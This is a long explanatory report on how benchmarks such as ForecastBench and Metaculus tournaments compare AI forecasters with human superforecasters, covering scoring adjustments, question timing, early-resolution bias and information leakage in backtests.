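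The main leaderboard adds market questions. New systems wait 50 days to join it because *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, found that it takes about that long to estimate a model's accuracy reliably. The wait makes the ranking more stable, but a new system's score still covers only forecasts of up to 30 days and market questions that have already resolved. Questions that resolve early are also more likely to resolve Yes, which is a problem for live tests in general. By mid-July, a system that first entered on 10 May and took part in every later round would have 7-day results from five rounds and 30-day results from three, but no results for longer horizons.

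The superforecasters' results have a very different mix of lead times. They gave their forecasts in July 2024, so five of their eight dates have passed, and the next, at three years, is in July 2027. In the 2024 paper, which covered lead times up to 180 days, they had 422 scored forecasts on dataset questions. By August 2026 they had 521, and the increase of 99 is about what the one-year forecasts would add. Roughly three-fifths of their dataset results therefore have lead times of 90 days or more, while a system that had just joined the main leaderboard would have none that long.

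Testing only at short range favors whichever group loses accuracy faster as lead time grows, and it is hard to say whether that is AI systems or people. Results split by lead time would help to settle this, but the main tables in the 2024 paper pool the 7-, 30-, 90- and 180-day forecasts. In that pooled comparison, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, members of the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. The leaderboard separates scores by question type rather than lead time. The institute publishes the forecasts, so other researchers could calculate the split by lead time.

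### Market questions that are still open

The institute has changed how it treats unresolved market questions. Karger and colleagues originally scored them against the crowd's forecast from the previous day, and ForecastBench (2025), a set of conference slides, still gives that rule. The original rule had the advantage of counting every question from the first night.

The disadvantage was that it rewarded agreement with the crowd. Suppose a market puts an event at 10% when its true chance is 5%. As long as the price stays at 10%, a forecaster who copies it has an error of zero, while one who correctly says 5% has an error of 0.0025. Once the question resolves, the ranking reverses in expectation, with an expected error of 0.05 for the copier and 0.0475 for the better forecaster.

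Unresolved market questions no longer seem to count toward scores. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions, reproduces the superforecasters' published market score using only the 57 of their 90 questions that had resolved by August 2026. The current rule is fairer to a forecaster who disagrees with the crowd, but a question about Mars in 2030 may not affect anyone's score for years.

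### Adjusting for difficulty

New AI systems and the superforecasters answered different questions, so the institute adjusts each Brier score for question difficulty. It measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the due date. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.0830, while the due-date price scored 0.1003. Their adjusted score is the difference, −0.0173, which corresponds to a skill score of about 17% relative to the due-date price.

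Dataset questions have no market price, so the institute fits a statistical model in which each score depends on the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty. The model compares forecasters who never answered the same questions through others whose questions overlap with theirs. Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, shared no questions with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them depended entirely on AI models that came in between.

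Those linking models can bias the adjusted scores in favour of newer AI. Suppose an old model scored 0.15 on the 2024 questions, where the superforecasters scored 0.12. A year later it scores 0.17 on new questions that are no harder, only because its training data is a year older. The estimated difficulty of the new questions could then be 0.02 too high. A new system that scores 0.14 on them would get an adjusted score of 0.12 and appear to match the superforecasters. The institute limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, but a model's knowledge also ages within that year.

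The adjustment is still much better than using raw scores. Dominus reports that in the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true rankings, compared with 0.64 for rankings by ordinary Brier score.

It also assumes that a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions, but Dominus found that it isn't. When the market's error on a question is higher by 0.1, the average forecaster's error is higher by only about 0.067, so a forecaster who happens to get uncertain questions will look better. The superforecasters did not benefit from this, since correcting for their mix of questions slightly improves their adjusted score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

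### Why the superforecasters' index fell

The last step is to convert the adjusted score to the Brier Index. Under the interpretation in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026), a forecaster would get an index of 70.6 by giving a 70.6% probability to every event that happened and 29.4% to every event that did not. An index of 70.6 does not mean 70.6% of the forecasts were right.

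Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index, like the Brier score, rewards honest forecasts, but readers pointed out an error. On a single question, the index depends on the absolute error instead of the squared error, so a forecaster who believes 70% would do best to forecast 100%. They corrected this in March 2026 and showed that the incentive to exaggerate almost disappears with ten or more independent questions. The rankings did not change, because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them.

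A negative number like −0.0173 has no square root, so the institute first adds back the average error of the due-date price across all resolved market questions. That average changes as questions resolve, and it rose by 37% between April and August 2026.

| Market questions | 9 April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the due-date price | 0.0562 | 0.0769 |
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
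| Sum | 0.0389 | 0.0596 |
| Superforecasters' Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The superforecasters' score fell 4.7 points although neither their forecasts nor their margin over the market had changed. Other entrants' scores shift for the same reason, so the drift does not change who is ahead on a given day, but it makes comparisons between dates unreliable. Cassi AI, a developer of forecasting systems, had the best AI index on market questions in August, 76.6. Comparing that with the superforecasters' 80.3 from April would put the humans 3.7 points ahead, when Cassi's system was one point ahead.

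### The July 2026 parity claim

The best AI systems had been getting closer to the superforecasters. In October 2025 the superforecasters had an overall adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. In March 2026 the figures were 0.086 and 0.103, and the projected date of parity, assuming a straight-line trend, was March 2027 using Brier scores or May 2027 using the Brier Index. In a survey that the institute published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters on the benchmark, which is more than parity, in 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

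The Forecasting Research Institute announced its parity result on 16 July 2026. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. Another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI had done before. On the preliminary leaderboard, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

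The institute tested the hypothesis that each leading system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, 14% of the time. None of the four results is strong evidence of a difference, but they don't prove equal accuracy either, because a test with few questions can miss a real gap.

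The superforecasters' market score is uncertain because it rests on 57 questions. Dominus gives a 95% interval for their adjusted score of −0.0354 to −0.0016. On the August scale, that corresponds to an index from about 73 to 80, so Cassi's one-point lead is very weak evidence that it forecasts better. The institute says the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also warns that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the comparison with the 2024 forecasts becomes less reliable over time.

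The number of AI entrants also favours AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a survey respondent who warned that with enough attempts, one system would pass the human score by luck. The superforecasters have one set of forecasts, while Dominus counted 527 AI and human entries with enough resolved market questions to test. Even if many systems were only as good as the superforecasters, the luckiest of them would rank higher.

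The timing of the questions probably helps the superforecasters on the market half of the test. For a system that first entered on 10 May, every market question resolved by mid-July had a lead time of 67 days or less, whereas the superforecasters' questions had had two years to resolve. Market prices tend to be easier to beat when resolution is far off, which may explain part of the superforecasters' margin.

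### What a frozen price is worth

The institute values market questions because they often call for judgement about one-off events. But every entrant on the main leaderboard receives a market price, and some models mostly repeat it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Copying helped it stay at the top of the market ranking, ahead of newer models. *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment's reply to the parity claim, objects that nobody has established whether the current leaders forecast independently or just process market prices.

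Dominus measured how much the price helps by comparing pairs of test runs in which the institute's baseline models answered the same questions with and without it. The price raised the Brier Index by about 16 points in the median pair and helped in 29 of 30 pairs. The table shows where the results fall on the August scale.

| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
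| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The frozen price, copied exactly | 70.9 |
| The price on the due date, copied exactly | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the market price, the baseline models did little better than a constant forecast of 50%. When given the price, they made forecasts that were less accurate than the price itself. These models had no search tools, so the price was often their only recent information. A system that reads the news would probably gain less from seeing the price.

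Giving AI systems the market price makes them look better than they would in a test of independent forecasting. It doesn't clearly favour them over the superforecasters, who also saw a frozen price on all 90 of their market questions. Some superforecasters used it openly, including one who wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Copying one market price also can't explain Cassi's lead over the superforecasters, because both kinds of copying in the table score several points below them.

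The frozen price was also out of date when the forecasts were due. On 3,175 resolved questions, the price on the freeze date had a Brier score of 0.0843, and the price on the due date scored 0.0767. About ten days of news reduced the error by 9%, so any entrant who looks up the latest price before submitting has an advantage. A system with web access could find nearly the same price on the due date, although Dominus considers the due-date score unattainable for entrants who copy the market price, because the organisers never supplied the due-date price.

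An AI system's forecasts can resemble market prices without being copied from them. One anonymous system on the main leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of its forecasts. But about half of all market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where competent forecasters will often agree. Entrants do not have to reveal what information they gave their models.

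Dominus also tested whether each of the 527 entries did better or worse than the market. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 were worse and none was better. The adjusted score uses the due-date price, so this test was harder than the comparison Dominus describes, which uses the less accurate price that forecasters saw.

Without the correction, the two strongest results are for Cassi's system (adjusted score −0.0220, p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that both deserve a separate test because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were part of the benchmark's design from the start. But the institute singled out Cassi's system because it was already leading, and the August test reused results from before that announcement, so the system's p-value overstates the evidence.

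Good Judgment also points to a Financial Times test on interest rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. An AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its explanations, relied heavily on market-based trackers. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they kept their probability of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The test covers only about 14 decisions, because it began with November 2024 and the Fed usually decides on rates eight times a year. The AI's part of the test was also a backtest.

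### Human forecasts from July 2024

Good Judgment's main objection is that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with people who forecast once, in July 2024. The age of those forecasts doesn't lower their score on market questions, because the adjustment compares them with prices from the same time. But forecasts from 2024 can't show how good superforecasters are now. They may have improved, perhaps by using AI themselves, which would mean the old baseline favours AI. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, AI systems are being compared with a harder standard than the superforecasters were, which would favour the humans.

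The company also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and with little updating, although research on superforecasting shows that teams do better than individuals. This objection is only partly right. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters for a nine-day exercise. Each began with 20 questions, and about halfway through they could see one another's forecasts and reasoning and discuss each question. Still, a few days of discussion is a weak substitute for working in an established team. Each question received about eight forecasts on average, and some received only three, while Good Judgment says it normally uses at least 16 people.

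Neither AI systems nor superforecasters can revise a forecast after the deadline, but this rule may hurt the superforecasters more if updating is one of their particular strengths. The two sides differed more in how recent their information was. AI teams submit within a day of receiving the questions, but a superforecaster who answered on the first day and never returned to the question had up to nine days less news. The difference between the frozen price and the due-date price, which indicates how much that could matter, was 0.0076. That is larger than the 0.0047 by which Cassi's system led the superforecasters on adjusted scores. The superforecasters could revise their answers during the exercise, so the real disadvantage was probably smaller.

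AI developers have also had two years to study the benchmark. The sources and templates of the dataset questions are public, so a team can build tools for those data series, whereas the superforecasters first saw the questions in 2024. The institute accepts that dataset questions may suit AI, because they reward looking up data and calculating base rates. Good Judgment replies that some market questions are much like dataset questions. Two of the institute's own examples are whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

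Researchers could test current models on the 2024 questions that the superforecasters answered, but only as a backtest. In one backtest on two resolved rounds, an AI system had a Brier score of 0.108 and the superforecasters had 0.111, but *AI forecasting in 2026* treats this kind of result as inconclusive. Live tests with new human forecasts don't rely on backtesting. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's professionals as an example of people still far ahead of AI, but in Wilson's December results the professionals' lead was too small to distinguish from chance.

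### The new superforecaster round

The institute announced in July that it would collect new superforecaster forecasts in the fall of 2026, along with updated dataset questions and questions about ranges of possible values. No results from the new round had appeared by early December. On 19 November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions. He had recently spoken to people at the institute, but his evidence from ForecastBench was still the July announcement.

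Good Judgment expects that another single round of forecasts would also become outdated. It would prefer a continuing competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts. The questions would come from decision-makers and cover a range of lead times.

In a new round, superforecasters and current AI systems could answer the same questions at the same time, so comparing them would not require a link through older models. Long-range results would still take just as long to arrive. If superforecasters submit their forecasts in November 2026, the first comparison will cover one week, the 180-day results will arrive in May 2027, and the one-year results will arrive in November 2027.

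## How question timing affects live AI tournaments

ForecastBench compares this year's AI systems with forecasts that people made in 2024. Metaculus avoids that mismatch in FutureEval, its series of AI tournaments, where people and bots (AI systems that research and submit forecasts automatically) answer the same questions within the same three days. Timing still affects the results because the rules determine how long each side can work, how recent its news is and how far in the future the outcomes can be.

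### FutureEval's timing rules

Metaculus runs three FutureEval seasons a year, each about four months long, and plans 300 to 500 questions per season. In spring 2026, it scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Ten "Pros", forecasters Metaculus selects for their record on the site, answered 99 of the same questions.

Pros have three days to answer a shared question, but bots can answer only in the last 90 minutes of that period. Metaculus scores the forecasts that stand when the question closes, and the outcome comes later.

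The three-day window helps the Pros, who can see one another's forecasts and discuss each question in the comments. The 90-minute limit hinders the bots less than it would hinder a person. De Neufville estimates in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a human forecaster like himself a week. He works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. Reliability is a bigger problem for the bots than the time limit. A new question opens to them every two hours, day and night, and many bots missed some questions because of outages or badly formatted answers.

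Forecasting last helps the bots, because they can read news that appeared after a Pro's last visit. Metaculus hides the Pros' forecasts from them, so they can't copy those. The value of the extra news depends on how soon the outcome comes. In the earlier example of an index 3% below a threshold, three days of news lowers a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.112 to 0.088 if the outcome is seven trading days away, but only from 0.210 to 0.199 if it is 33 trading days away. A Pro who answers on the first day and never returns misses this improvement, but can get nearly all of it by checking again just before the close.

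Scoring at the close helps the Pros, because nobody has to keep a forecast up to date for weeks. It also gives both sides the same nominal lead time on every question.

It is less clear whom the season's end date helps. Software can gather news quickly, which is an advantage on short questions. But language models did worst relative to Kalshi prices shortly before resolution, although those prices came from traders who could react to news at any moment.

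### Six seasons of bots against Pros

To compare the two sides, Metaculus combines the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and does the same for ten bots. It picks the bots by their scores on that season's other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team. For yes/no and multiple-choice questions, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability for the actual outcome / Pro team's probability for it)

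If the bots gave the actual outcome a probability of 72% and the Pros gave it 80%, the score is −10.5. A negative average means the Pros were more accurate.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
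| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

Wilson reports a two-sided p-value of 0.935 for summer, which implies the interval in the last row. The spring p-value of 0.247 is one-sided, and its two-sided equivalent is about 0.49. Neither season shows a reliable difference between the teams, and the change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784). But the summer interval is too wide to establish a tie, since it is consistent with either team having given the actual outcome about 6% more probability than the other did.

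All six results come from short lead times. The spring season ran from 7 January to 15 April, and its questions resolved between January and May. Lead times were therefore at most 144 days for questions from the first day and 46 days for those from the last. The tournaments of 2024 and early 2025 each lasted a quarter, so their lead times were probably even shorter. Metaculus does not break the scores down by lead time, and none of the scores measures how bots compare with Pros on forecasts made half a year ahead.

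The lack of a breakdown also makes the bots' progress harder to measure. Suppose the bots give the eventual outcome 60% and the Pros give it 75%, for a score of −22. Closer to the event, when almost everyone knows what will happen, the same teams might say 95% and 97%, for a score of −2. A season with more forecasts made close to the event would show a smaller gap even if the bots had not improved.

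There are signs that the bots improved. In Q2 2025, a simple Metaculus bot that ran OpenAI's o3 model with a standard prompt came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best bot of this type came 18th out of 173, so other developers had found ways to get more out of similar models. Individual bots also gained on individual Pros. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

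In spring, the Pros scored better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bots were behind on yes/no questions (−2.5) and multiple-choice questions (−5.0) but ahead on numerical ones (+3.5), although these samples are small. One numerical question asked for the average US petrol price in April. If a question like that opens halfway through the month, half of the prices that make up the average already exist, and finding them matters more than predicting the rest.

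### Scoring one moment or a question's whole life

In most Metaculus competitions, unlike in FutureEval, questions stay open for weeks or months and forecasters can revise their answers at any time. Metaculus averages their scores over the whole time a question is open, so a forecast that stands for ten days counts ten times as much as one that stands for a day.

Suppose two people forecast a question that is open for 100 days and resolves Yes at the end. Omar says 50% on the first day and never updates his forecast. Ines starts at 40% but reads the news every day. She moves to 80% on day 41, when a court ruling makes the event likely, and to 95% on day 81, when officials announce a date.

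| When the scoring takes place | Omar's Brier score | Ines's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First day only | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Average over all 100 days | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Last day only | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

Omar made the better forecast at a lead time of 100 days, but Ines has a clearly better average score. Her whole advantage comes after the ruling, when anyone who had read about it could have changed their forecast in the same way.

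Scoring only the last day's forecasts would reward updating even more. FutureEval scores forecasts at a single moment and avoids this problem only because its questions close soon after they open. An evaluator who scores forecasts at a single moment has to choose one far enough from the outcome to test the ability they want to measure.

In an essay on its scoring system, Metaculus explains that averaging encourages people to keep updating, which it needs in order to give the public accurate forecasts in real time. It also acknowledges that someone with good judgement but no time to revise can score badly, which makes judgement harder to measure. To address this, it considered ranking people by the forecasts that stood when 10% of a question's life had passed, or scoring only the last forecast made before the site reveals the community prediction, usually two or three days after a question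 opens.

An average over a question's life also has no single lead time. Ines's 0.16 combines forecasts made from 100 days ahead to the final day, and a different mix of early and late forecasts could have produced the same number.

### The AI win in the Metaculus Cup

The Hindustan Times reported on 17 September 2026 that an AI had won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). The Cup is an open competition that attracts mostly human forecasters. Bots can enter but cannot win prizes.

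The Metaculus Cup bases its forecasting prize on "time-averaged scores" (christian, *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live, $5,000 Prize Pool*, 2025). About four new questions open each week. Many close early, while others can stay open for the full four months. Under the standard tournament rules in Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, an entrant's rank depends on the sum of their Peer scores, which measure how well they did compared with the other forecasters on each question. Entrants score zero on questions they skip and for any time before their first forecast on a question.

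These rules reward entrants who answer every question early and continually check the news, which software can do more easily than a person with a job. De Neufville describes how Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Cup question and monitored Vatican newsletters for another.

Small delays in updating can be enough to change the ranking. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, a bot called laertes led with 660.6 points, and the best human had 620.6. Suppose a question is open for 30 days, and news raises the probability that a well-informed person would give the eventual outcome from 50% to 90%. Someone who updates three days sooner than an otherwise identical rival gains

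(3/30) × 100 × ln(0.9/0.5) = 5.9 points

Seven such questions would account for the whole 40-point lead. But laertes may also have made better early forecasts, so these questions may not be the reason it led. Metaculus could check by ranking the same entrants on the forecasts they had standing 10% of the way through each question's life.

FutureEval's summer season is a rough comparison because it covered about the same months without rewarding updates. Pros took the top four individual places in that season. However, its questions were different, and Metaculus chooses its Pros for their past accuracy, whereas anyone can enter the Cup. De Neufville considers results like the Cup's closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. The win is still good evidence that an AI can keep many forecasts up to date better than the people who entered, but much weaker evidence about how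 well it forecasts events months ahead. Many users of forecasts need the kind of regular updating that the Cup rewards.

### Questions that resolve early

Live tournaments have another timing problem when organisers publish scores before all the questions have resolved. Consider 100 unrelated questions that open on 1 January and ask whether something will happen by the end of the year. Each event has a 30% chance of happening, and the risk is the same every day. After 60 days, the expected number that have happened is

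100 × (1 − 0.7^(60/365)) = 5.7

Only those six or so questions have resolved, all of them Yes, because none can resolve No until the deadline. The table compares a calibrated forecaster who said 30% every time with a reckless one who said 90%.

| Days elapsed | Expected Yes | Expected No | Brier score for saying 30% | Brier score for saying 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
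| 180 | 16 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 364 | 30 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 365 | 30 | 70 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

The calibrated forecaster looks worse than someone who always says 50%, and the reckless one looks nearly perfect. More data does not help until the last day, and the sample on day 364 is just as misleading as the one on day 60, despite being five times larger. The calibrated forecaster also looks badly underconfident, because every event in the sample that they gave a 30% chance has happened.

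The bias remains when forecasters are compared with each other. On FutureEval's head-to-head scale, a forecaster who said 40% beats one who said 30% by 29 points per question on the questions that resolve early, but loses by an average of 2 points over the full set.

Some questions have the opposite bias. The question "Will the prime minister stay in office until 31 December?" can resolve early only as No, so early scores favour forecasters who gave low probabilities.

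A leaderboard usually mixes long questions with short ones that have reached their deadlines, which dilutes the bias. Suppose the tournament also had 100 thirty-day questions, each with a 30% chance. On day 60, the calibrated forecaster's average score over all resolved questions would be about 0.225 instead of 0.21. This small error could still change the order of closely matched entrants. ForecastBench's market questions have the same problem.

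Early resolution can also distort forecasts when scores are averaged over time. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve Yes at any time but No only at the end. If the average covered only the days before resolution, forecasters could improve their scores by giving probabilities that are too high at first and lowering them later.

A two-month question shows why. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening at the end of the first month and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance at the end of the second. An honest forecast in the first month is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. But if the event happens at the end of that month, the first month's forecast makes up the entire score, while otherwise it makes up only half. In the expected score, the first month's forecast therefore has these weights:

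Yes: 0.20 × 1 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.28

No: 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.32

The forecast with the best expected score is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.32), or 47%, even though the forecaster believes the probability is 36%. Metaculus prevents this by scoring the time between an early resolution and the scheduled close as zero, a rule it calls score truncation. The first month then always makes up half of the score, and the best forecast is again 36%. The rule can disappoint someone who was right about an event that happened early, because most of the scores being averaged are zeros.

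Truncation corrects the incentive, but an unfinished leaderboard can still be biased. The Cup standings of 20 August could include only questions that had already resolved, so they may have favoured entrants who leaned towards Yes on long questions.

### Waiting for a common resolution date

The bias disappears if the organisers score each question at its deadline instead of when it resolves. In the example with 100 questions, none would count on day 60, not even the six with known answers. On 31 December all 100 would count, and the calibrated forecaster's expected score would be 0.21. To get valid results sooner, the organisers can also ask in January whether each event will happen within 60 days. The true chance of each event is then 5.7%, and a calibrated forecaster's expected score on day 60 is 0.054, counting the roughly 94 questions that resolve No.

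FutureEval's final results largely avoid the bias because its questions must resolve during or soon after the season, and Metaculus analyses them afterwards. Wilson's spring analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), came out on 2 September, about three months after the last questions resolved.

Even when questions share a deadline, official answers can arrive after it. Metaculus waits 100 days after the end of a period before it finalises its accuracy rankings, because figures such as annual US GDP may not be published until March. Some questions are still unresolved by then. Leaving them out should distort the results less than counting early resolutions, as long as the delay does not depend on whether the answer is Yes or No.

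Metaculus and Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, run a contest that ranks all entrants on the forecasts they had in place on 17 January 2026, and later updates do not count (*ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026*). *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest* asked readers for questions whose answers would be known by the end of the year, which allows lead times of up to 348 days. Bots can also enter, so once the last questions resolve, the contest should provide a live comparison of people and AI at longer lead times than FutureEval covers.

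## Retrieval and training cutoffs in backtests

A backtest can take an afternoon, instead of a year, to cover lead times as long as those in the Metaculus/ACX contest. Its score measures forecasting ability only if the model has no information from after the supposed forecast date, which is hard to ensure.

### How a 60-day forecast can lose its lead time

Suppose that in December 2026 a researcher backtests the question about the mayor of Port Ellery. The vote took place on 20 September, and the researcher wants a forecast from 60 days earlier. The researcher picks the question from a list of resolved ones, chooses a model, and looks up its training cutoff. The researcher then tells the model in the prompt that today is 22 July and sets the search tool to leave out pages with a later date. Finally, the researcher scores the forecast and records it with a lead time of 60 days.

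That label stays the same whatever the model has seen, but the effective lead time does not.

| Newest information that reaches the model | Effective lead time |
|---|---|
| News articles from 22 July | 60 days |
| An article from 15 July, on a page whose sidebar now mentions a poll of 31 August | 20 days |
| The city's list of mayors, dated 2019 but updated after the vote | 0 days |
| Training data that runs to October | 0 days |

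In the last two cases, the model can look up or recall the result, so it isn't forecasting. The choice of question can also reveal the answer, even if the model has no access to later documents.

### Search results with the wrong date

Google and DuckDuckGo let users restrict a search to pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested these filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. They set the cutoff to the day each question opened and collected roughly 100 pages per question. A language model then graded each page for information from after the cutoff.

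| Result | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with a page that gave the answer or strongly hinted at it | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with a page that gave the answer | 41% | 55% |

One question, with a cutoff in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023, and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a launch in December 2023. Checking a page's own date does not always catch such leaks. One page gave 2020 as its last update but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an answer by omission, since a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and mentions no war shows that there was none by 2024.

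El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025. With clean pages, its Brier score was 0.242, about the same as with no pages. With only pages that gave or strongly hinted at the answer, its score improved to 0.108. This shows how much leaks can help, but it doesn't measure how much relying on date filters inflates scores in a typical backtest. The model received only leaked pages, about five per question, whereas in an ordinary backtest they would be mixed in with dozens of harmless ones. The study also used only questions for which Google searches had revealed the answer.

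Leakage was more common with older cutoffs. Among Google's results, 46% of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021, compared with 27% when it was in 2025. For outcomes in the same month, a one-year backtest needs a cutoff 11 months earlier than a one-month backtest, so its pages have had longer to change. Leakage could therefore inflate the measured accuracy of long-range forecasts most and hide some of the decline in accuracy with lead time.

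A search engine can leak later information even when every page it returns was written before the cutoff, because its ranking may use data from after the cutoff. Checking the pages individually would not detect this. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic.

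Some researchers add a second filter that reads each page. *OracleProto* (2026) includes an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed through such a filter. A language model flagged 137 of them for stating a fact from after the cutoff, and human reviewers agreed with every flag. The reviewers found no leaks in 1,000 of the unflagged results, but up to about 30 of the rest could still contain leaks.

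A low leak rate per page can mean a high leak rate per question. If leaks occurred at random and a model read 50 pages for each question, about half the questions would have at least one leak. In practice, leaks probably cluster, and many have no bearing on the answer. The filter can also introduce bias. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may be misleading when it first appears and be corrected later. The filter removes it, although a real forecaster would have read the misleading version.

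### Why telling a model to forget does not work

Researchers usually guard against remembered outcomes by choosing questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff. But developers publish that date as a guide for users and don't guarantee it. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date for a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November, which the two governments had not announced until 8 November. The model could have guessed, since in October the press was already discussing a visit. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

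Few questions have resolved since recent models' training cutoffs, so some researchers use older questions and instruct the model to ignore everything after a certain date. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction on nine models, telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023. About 200 of the Metaculus questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and about 275 resolved after all of them. Metaculus users had found the two sets about equally hard, with scores of 0.232 and 0.243, so if the instruction worked, the models' scores on the two sets should have been about equal too.

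The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets. The remaining gap in Brier scores was 0.086 for models trained to reason at length and 0.064 for the others. The instruction worked better for business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, than for politics, where it closed 33%. Models have probably read much more about election results than about company figures.

The instruction fails because it changes what a model writes without removing what the model learned in training. A remembered outcome can still influence the probability even when the written reasoning mentions only older facts. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, and its explanation was that such ceasefires are rare. That reasoning is sound, but readers can't tell from it whether the model also remembered that the war had continued.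 Under 2% of the explanations referred to anything after the cutoff, and the group of models with the fewest such references had the larger gap.

Questions from late 2024 provide a further check because they fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1 (lower is better). On questions from after both cutoffs, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

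### Questions chosen with hindsight

A backtest can use only questions whose answers are already known, and this can help a model infer the answer. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so a model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can work out that the answer must be No. The same bias distorts live leaderboards when some of their questions have not yet resolved.

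*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), by Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, is one of the best-known early backtests. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of its questions had an answer only because they had resolved early. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another set of questions, the share was at least 10%.

Writing questions from old news articles creates a different bias, because journalists mostly report things that happened. Daily Oracle, a benchmark that Dai, Teehan and Ren introduced in *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2025), generates its questions this way. One of its questions is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues judged over 90% of the questions too specific in this way, and even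 weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of the yes/no questions correctly. They show that a model could have exploited such flaws, but not that the flaws changed any published conclusion.

### How the cutoff sets the difficulty

Even without leaks, the choice of retrieval cutoff can matter more than the choice of model. For the earlier question of whether a price will be higher in 100 trading days than it is today, the table shows the expected Brier score of a perfect forecaster who has all the news up to the cutoff.

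| Retrieval cutoff | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The day the question opens | 0.25 |
| 38 trading days before the outcome | 0.144 |
| One trading day before the outcome | 0.023 |
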